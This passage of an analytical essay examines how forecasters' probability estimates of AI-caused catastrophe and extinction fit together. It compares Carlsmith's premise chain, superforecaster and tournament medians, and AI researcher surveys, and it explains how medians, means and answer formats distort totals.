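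Soares charges that people drift towards 50% on each premise, which would give about 1.6% for six premises. The individual answers give some evidence that the superforecasters did not do this. Half of the 18 gave at least one premise 1% or less, or 99% or more, and twelve gave some premise 10% or less. The median of their 18 products is 0.2%. Low totals in this group come mainly from one or two very low figures. Whether those figures are too low is a question about AI more than about how people multiply, except where a low figure came from misreading the condition.

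### Why the group's premises don't multiply to the group's answer

After the September round, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 everyone had a last chance to update. The May column below gives the median of everyone's last forecast, and the September column gives the median among the original 21, leaving out missing answers:

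| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
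| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he had, and the others much lower ones. Their combined probability for the premises up to a trillion dollars of damage was 10%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 14%. The main difference came at the next premise, humanity's loss of power, which the superforecasters thought very unlikely even after a disaster of that size.

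The overall figure for May is 1%, five times the 0.2% product of the premise estimates. Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the group contradicted itself. In September, the overall figure was 0.3%, lower than the product of 0.9%, even though most of the forecasters had calculated their overall figures by multiplying.

The gap arises because the product of several medians is not the median of the products. Consider two invented groups, each with three forecasters who judge two premises and multiply them correctly:

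| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Third forecaster | Product of the medians | Median of the products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 9% |
| Group B | 100% × 20% = 20% | 20% × 100% = 20% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 20% |

Everyone in both groups is consistent, but multiplying the medians gives an answer much too high for Group A and much too low for Group B.

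The September superforecasters resembled Group A. Most of them thought that some premise was very unlikely, but they disagreed about which one. AI expert 8 gave a 0.001% probability to the trillion dollars of damage, and one non-expert gave 5% to APS systems becoming possible at all. Taking the median at each premise leaves out these individual low estimates. Among the 18 forecasters with complete figures, the medians for the six premises multiply to 1.3%, about seven times the median of the forecasters' individual products.

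The May result could come from a group like B, or from several people reporting overall figures above the products of their own premise estimates, as four superforecasters had done in September. The group medians are consistent with both explanations, so the gap between 1% and 0.2% is not evidence that superforecasters judge a chain differently from the whole.

Means are safe to compare when the parts of a list add up, but not when the premises of a chain multiply. In Group A the mean for each premise is 50%, and multiplying these means gives 25%, while the mean of the three products is about 14%. Only the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, gives the same result whether it is applied to the premises or to the products. But a single answer of 0% makes the whole group's result zero, and one of the 21 superforecasters did give 0.0% to humanity's loss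 of power.

### Averaging and the failure to update

Averaging a group's estimates for each premise before multiplying also repeats the mistake that Yudkowsky accuses individuals of making. Suppose a reader thinks that either Garfinkel or Kokotajlo is right about every premise and can't decide which. Garfinkel's product is 0.4% and Kokotajlo's is 44%, so the reader should put the risk at their average, about 22%. A reader who instead averages their answers to each premise and multiplies the averages gets 7.7%.

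The lower figure is wrong because it ignores what the reader would learn about whose estimates to trust if the first four premises came true. Kokotajlo gave those premises a combined probability of 47%, and Garfinkel gave them 1.8%. If all four came true, the reader should be about 96% sure that Kokotajlo was the one who understood the situation. The reader should then give the fifth premise a probability of about 93%, close to Kokotajlo's 95%, instead of 62.5%, the simple average of the two men's figures.

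The same reasoning applies to anyone who takes other people's views into account while estimating a chain of premises. How much it matters depends on whether the people who are pessimistic about one premise are also pessimistic about the next. Among the nine invited reviewers with complete figures, those who thought it more likely that safe systems would be much harder to build (the third premise) also thought a permanent loss of power more likely (the fifth). The rank correlation between the two answers is 0.95, where 1 would mean that the reviewers fell in exactly the same order on both. Learning that the third premise was true would therefore be a reason to trust the pessimists in this group on the fifth.

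AI expert 8 was certain that safe systems would be much harder to build but gave humanity's loss of power a probability of only 1%. Among the 18 superforecasters, the correlation between the same two answers is close to zero. The superforecasters seem to have treated the premises more like separate questions. That could mean that they followed the instructions better and judged each step on its own evidence. Or they may never have formed a general picture of how the premises fit together, in which case their answers to the later premises may not reflect how different the world would be if the earlier ones had come true. Both explanations are guesses, and the correlations come from small groups.

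### A shorter chain from the same forecasters

The superforecasters also answered a question that skipped most of the premises. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070, they estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. The May 2023 median was 6%. The median for AGI existing by 2070 was 40%, so multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six premises. The caution about multiplying medians applies here too.

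The higher figure doesn't show that fewer steps give higher answers, because the question about AGI also allows 130 more years for things to go wrong and covers any loss of control, not only the kind that Carlsmith described. Still, the figure is the closest the exercise comes to a direct estimate from the same people, who judged the whole path from AGI to catastrophe at once. A cleaner test would have varied the number of steps and kept the date and definitions the same.

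The group also gave 80% to APS systems becoming possible by 2070 but only 40% to AGI existing by then. A system could outperform the best humans at hacking or military strategy without being able to do everything people do, and it could be feasible to build a system that nobody builds. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures are compatible, but he wasn't sure that the definitions justify so large a gap. The two phrases probably call different things to mind, and if so, part of the gap comes from how the events were described.

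Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He wasn't sure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions decades away, where nobody has a track record, and he saw the final premise as more a matter of philosophy than forecasting. Some AI safety researchers would give superforecasters even less weight, because they think superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. These objections concern accuracy and don't bear on whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other.

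These numbers are old. The superforecasters' first round took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the last update came in May 2023. AI developers have since built systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is close to what Carlsmith meant by agentic planning. People answering today would have much more evidence about the first two premises, and some might change their minds about the others. Calculated totals have the same limitation in newer estimates. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a five-stage estimate in 2025, but its 2.6% total is again the product of the stages, so it would be consistent with them even if every stage were badly wrong.

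## Totals against separate causes in surveys of extinction risk

Most of the people who worked through Carlsmith's premises calculated their overall figure from their other answers, so the two were bound to be consistent. Testing whether forecasters judge the whole differently from its parts requires asking about the whole separately. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, estimated the probability of human extinction from each of several causes and the total probability of extinction. The probabilities for the separate causes should add up to the total.

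Rose Hadshar gives the results in a post written with FRI. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. These are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, with the sums added:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
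| Other non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the causes | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, judged separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen figures come from a survey FRI ran after the tournament. FRI had left engineered pandemics out of the main questions because the funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information.

### A total larger than its parts

If the forecasters' judgments were subadditive, their probabilities for the separate causes should add up to more than their probability for the total, but they add up to less. The sum is about 88% of the total for catastrophe and less than half of it for extinction. The gap is proportionally wider for extinction by 2050, where the probabilities for AI, nuclear weapons and other non-human causes add up to 0.04%, compared with 0.3% for extinction from any cause.

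Some of the difference may be real, because the list leaves out chemical weapons, technologies nobody has invented yet, and climate change. FRI dropped climate change because climate experts thought it too slow to meet the definition of catastrophe and very unlikely to cause extinction. But a forecaster who took the medians at face value would have to give these omitted causes a combined 0.53%, more than AI. Support theory would instead predict that forecasters give too little probability to causes that aren't listed separately.

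The medians are a more likely explanation. They can make consistent people look subadditive, as in the earlier example, but they can also make the separate causes seem to add up to less than the total. Suppose three forecasters all put the total at 1%, but one assigns all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pandemics. The median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 1%. Forecasters who disagree about which cause is most dangerous will produce a gap like the one in the table, and that gap could easily conceal some subadditivity.

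### Mean annual risks

Means don't have this problem. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated them from the answers of all the participants, specialists included. He first converted each probability of extinction by 2100 into the constant yearly risk that would produce it over the 78 years from 2023, and left out answers of exactly zero. The sums below are again new arithmetic:

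| Type of average | AI | Nuclear war | Non-human causes except pathogens | Sum | Any cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.0084% | 0.149% | 0.165% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0013% | 0.00006% | 0.014% | 0.029% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 0.00005% | 0.006% | 0.014% |

The mean forecasts for the three causes add up to 90% of the mean forecast for the total, which leaves 10% for pathogens and everything else. There are several reasons not to rely on this apparent evidence that the tournament's forecasters were almost perfectly consistent.

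Nobody knows how much of the total the forecasters meant to leave for the missing causes. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which Hadshar lists for comparison, put AI at 10%, nuclear war at 0.1% and natural causes other than disease at 0.01%, out of a total of 16.7%. These three make up only 61% of his total, partly because he gives engineered pathogens 3.3%. If the forecasters agreed with him about the relative size of the omitted risks, 90% is far too much for the three causes, and the tournament's answers are subadditive after all. If they shared the superforecasters' view that pathogens are about 30 times less likely than AI to cause extinction, 90% might be about right.

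Converting to yearly risk also hides some inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of causing extinction by 2100, nuclear war 10%, and extinction from any cause 60%. These figures are consistent, but as yearly risks they become 0.885%, 0.135% and 1.168%, so the parts fall short of the total by about 0.15 percentage points. A second forecaster gives the same figures for AI and nuclear war but only 55% for the total, which breaks the additivity rule by five percentage points. After conversion, the parts and the total both come to 1.02%, so this forecaster looks consistent.

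The conversion makes almost no difference for forecasters who think extinction unlikely, but the means depend heavily on the other forecasters' answers. One in 20 forecasters gave a total equivalent to about 49% or more by 2100. The highest total was about 96%, and that answer alone adds 0.027 points to the mean of 0.165%, which is more than the gap between the total and the sum of the parts. The highest answer for non-human causes was 50%, which accounts for about 70% of that column's mean. If a handful of answers changed, the three causes could add up to well above or well below the total.

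The figures limit how large the random error could be. In Costello and Watts's model, no average can be lower than the error rate, d. The mean probability of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes was at most about 0.7%, so d for that question can't exceed about 0.7%, compared with about 25% for the Dublin students' judgments of the weather. With an error rate of 0.7%, the sum of the estimates for three separate causes would exceed the estimate for the total by only 1.4 percentage points. The error rate might be higher for AI, where the forecasters had less to go on. But in the model, the relative distortion is largest for rare events, and it would be wrong to apply the students' error rate to people who were willing to write 0.0001%.

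When people estimate very small probabilities, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, their errors probably multiply the answer instead of adding percentage points to it. Someone who believes the risk is one in 10,000 may write one in 1,000. Such errors raise the mean, because an answer ten times too high adds more than an answer ten times too low takes away. But if the errors are as large for the total as for the separate causes, they raise every mean by the same factor, and the causes still add up to the total. Random error is therefore a weaker reason to expect subadditivity in these surveys than in judgments about the weather.

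### What one forecaster's answers could show

Average forecasts can look consistent even when no individual's are. If one forecaster's probabilities for separate causes add up to five percentage points more than their estimate of total extinction risk, and another's add up to five points less, the differences cancel in the mean. A better test would use the individual answers, which FRI published.

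One test is to add each person's estimates for the three causes and see whether the sum exceeds their estimate of the total risk. Omitted causes can't explain an excess, since they would only raise the total, but overlap between causes might. For example, Hadshar's summary of the forecasters' arguments includes AI systems that kill people with nuclear weapons, which a forecaster could reasonably count under both AI and nuclear war. A more reliable test is whether a person's total is at least as high as their highest estimate for any one cause. A lower total is an error whatever the person believes about pandemics or overlap.

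Grilo's figures suggest that one participant may have rated non-human causes of extinction as more likely than extinction from any cause. The lowest total above zero was equivalent to about one in 100 billion by 2100. The lowest answer above zero for non-human causes was about one in 670 million, roughly 150 times higher. So whoever gave the lowest total either made this error, skipped the question on non-human causes, or answered it with exactly zero. Exact zeros were fairly common, with five of 157 people giving zero to extinction from any cause and ten of 161 giving zero to nuclear war.

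Every participant could see the questions on the causes and on the total, which should have made contradictions easier to avoid, but it is unclear whether the long questionnaire had that effect in practice. One person, who thought this was the tournament they had joined and left early, complained of having to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 questions on extinction. They wrote that it "felt a bit like a push poll", a campaign call disguised as a survey and meant to plant an idea. The Tel Aviv doctors may have taken their questions as hints in the same way. The complaint comes from a self-described sceptic who left, so it is weak evidence about those who stayed. Superforecasters who gave non-human causes 0.0043% don't seem to have felt much pressure to take every item on the list seriously.

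The payments also gave participants no direct reason to be consistent. FRI could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, so for questions beyond 2030 it paid people for predicting other participants' answers. Anyone who predicted the superforecasters' medians perfectly would have written 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 1% for the total, and would have had no reason to check what made up the rest of the 1%.

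The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This is compatible with additivity, because when the total is only 1%, the estimates for every cause have plenty of room to rise together. The pattern could come from a general belief that the world is fragile, or from how people use numbers, since someone who writes 2% when they mean "very unlikely" will do so for every cause. Asking the same people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, would help to tell which it is. A forecaster who also overestimates deaths from lightning probably has a problem with small probabilities, and their high estimates may have little to do with their views on AI.

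*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, offers another explanation for part of the disagreement. Four months of discussion hardly moved either side, which Karger and colleagues think fits people who look for evidence that confirms their view as the chance of embarrassing feedback recedes. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People who search this way would have unpacked their own side of the question most thoroughly. But the tournament didn't test this, and its results would look the same if the worried participants simply knew more about AI.

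We also can't use the forecasters' record to decide whether to believe the total or the parts. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

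### A condition that changed the question

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070 and to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% for their earlier estimates of extinction caused by AI. Hadshar reports this as a more than fourfold increase in the risk from AI.

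The follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. Read literally, it also covers extinction from asteroids and nuclear war, so the answer should be compared with the tournament's figure for extinction from any cause, which was also 1%. That would mean the superforecasters thought the arrival of AGI made no difference to the risk, which is hard to believe because they ranked AI as the most likely cause. Most of them presumably took the question to be about AI because it was conditional on AGI arriving.

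A person who puts the risk at 1% given AGI and 0.225% overall can't consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. In a separate exercise, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a median of 40% for AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by the 1% risk gives 0.4%, which is higher than the direct estimate. This runs against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying stages makes an estimate too low. It doesn't prove a contradiction, since the two groups used different definitions at different times and the figures are medians.

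### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI researchers have answered questions on extinction in larger numbers than superforecasters, mostly in surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three ways, and each wording went to a different random group:

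| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also deliberately use AI to kill everyone. The question about losing control should therefore get a lower answer than the question about AI advances in general, but its median answer was twice as high.

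This is a bigger violation than ordinary subadditivity because a single part exceeds the whole. Support theory allows this, since a general description can have less support than one of its parts. "Future AI advances" is vague and may bring medical research to mind as readily as disaster, while "human inability to control" describes the disaster. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul made the same kind of error about the break in diplomatic relations.

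Some researchers may instead have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated how likely extinction would then be. The wording doesn't rule this out, and such a conditional probability can be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general without contradiction.

The doubling also exaggerates the difference. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The mean rose by about three percentage points, or a fifth. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts had found the same medians, 5% and 10%, in its 2022 survey. It commented that the difference could reflect noise, since different random subsets had answered, or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge an event by how well it fits a typical picture. Getting the same result twice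 makes noise less plausible, though the medians fell on popular round numbers both times.

The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. The slightly lower mean is consistent with a few researchers expecting extinction from AI more than a century from now. But the equal medians also resemble the regular forecasters' answers about the Syrian government, which hardly changed when the period doubled. Asking the same researchers both questions would show whether they think the danger falls entirely within the century or had not considered the date.

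### All tasks or all occupations

The surveys contain a larger inconsistency about dates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

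In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, from 2016, gives a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120 years, a gap of 75 years.

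The order of the survey's questions may help explain the answers. Researchers in the occupations group estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, before they estimated a date for all jobs. The earlier questions unpack the ways the event could fail to happen. A person who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will give more weight to the possibility that machines cannot yet do everything than a person who has only read the phrase "every task".

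That would make the answer about tasks too early or the one about occupations too late, and we can't tell which from the survey. Thinking of a hard case is often a good way to estimate when the last of many things will happen. But a researcher who believes that no machine will replace a particular profession for a century may be thinking of customs and laws, which respondents were asked to set aside.

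The two dates also matter for estimates of catastrophe that rest on a chain of premises. One group of AI experts gives a better than even chance that machines can do every task by 2070, while another group, asked about occupations, gives a much lower probability. To reach the same estimate of catastrophe, the two groups would have to assign very different probabilities to the later premises.

The surveys also varied the answer format. Some researchers named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The second format produced later dates. AI Impacts combined the two because it saw no good reason to prefer either. This is sensible, but it makes the combined date depend on how many people it assigned to each format.

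### Percentages and odds

FRI found a much larger effect of format. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. FRI later gave the same people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

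The estimate of total extinction risk was 750,000 times lower in the odds survey than in the percentage survey, and the estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower. AI's share of the total changed much less, from 40% in the percentage survey to 50% in the odds survey. Both sets of answers would pass a test of coherence equally well, although at most one of them can be close to right.

The experiment introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which caused the fall. The two effects could be separated by giving some people the same rare events as percentages and others odds with more common examples, such as a one in six chance of rolling a five, as one commenter on FRI's announcement suggested.

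Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described a further experiment in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). When FRI removed the least likely events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest figure that remained, perhaps to express "as unlikely as possible" instead of a number. People who answer in percentages may do something similar. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing extinction at about 15%.

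FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or specialists by the time of the interview, so the same discount may not apply to experts. One FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for them because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A commenter pointed out that the effect could be much smaller than six orders of magnitude and still be large. Both points are reasonable. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030 shows that they were comfortable with tiny percentages, which is some evidence for the employee's view. The AI Impacts surveys are more vulnerable to the effect, because thousands of researchers typed in a percentage and many of them probably chose a familiar one.

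The answer format could also distort a comparison between the total and its parts. If a survey asked for the total as a percentage and the causes as odds, the causes could add up to almost nothing. Even if the survey used percentages throughout, people who won't write anything below 1% will give a list of ten causes at least 10% in total, however unlikely each cause is. Hedging on each cause would produce the same excess, but this excess would disappear with a different answer format.

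Karger's team was testing formats on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, where researchers can score the answers. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats gave more accurate answers than others, but warned that this difference might not last.

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly questions the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that repeated questions may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Repeating questions only a few weeks apart would also allow the test of random error described earlier. To measure subadditivity, the panel would need an experiment like the one proposed for superforecasters, with extinction from AI divided into misuse, loss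 of control and any other route.
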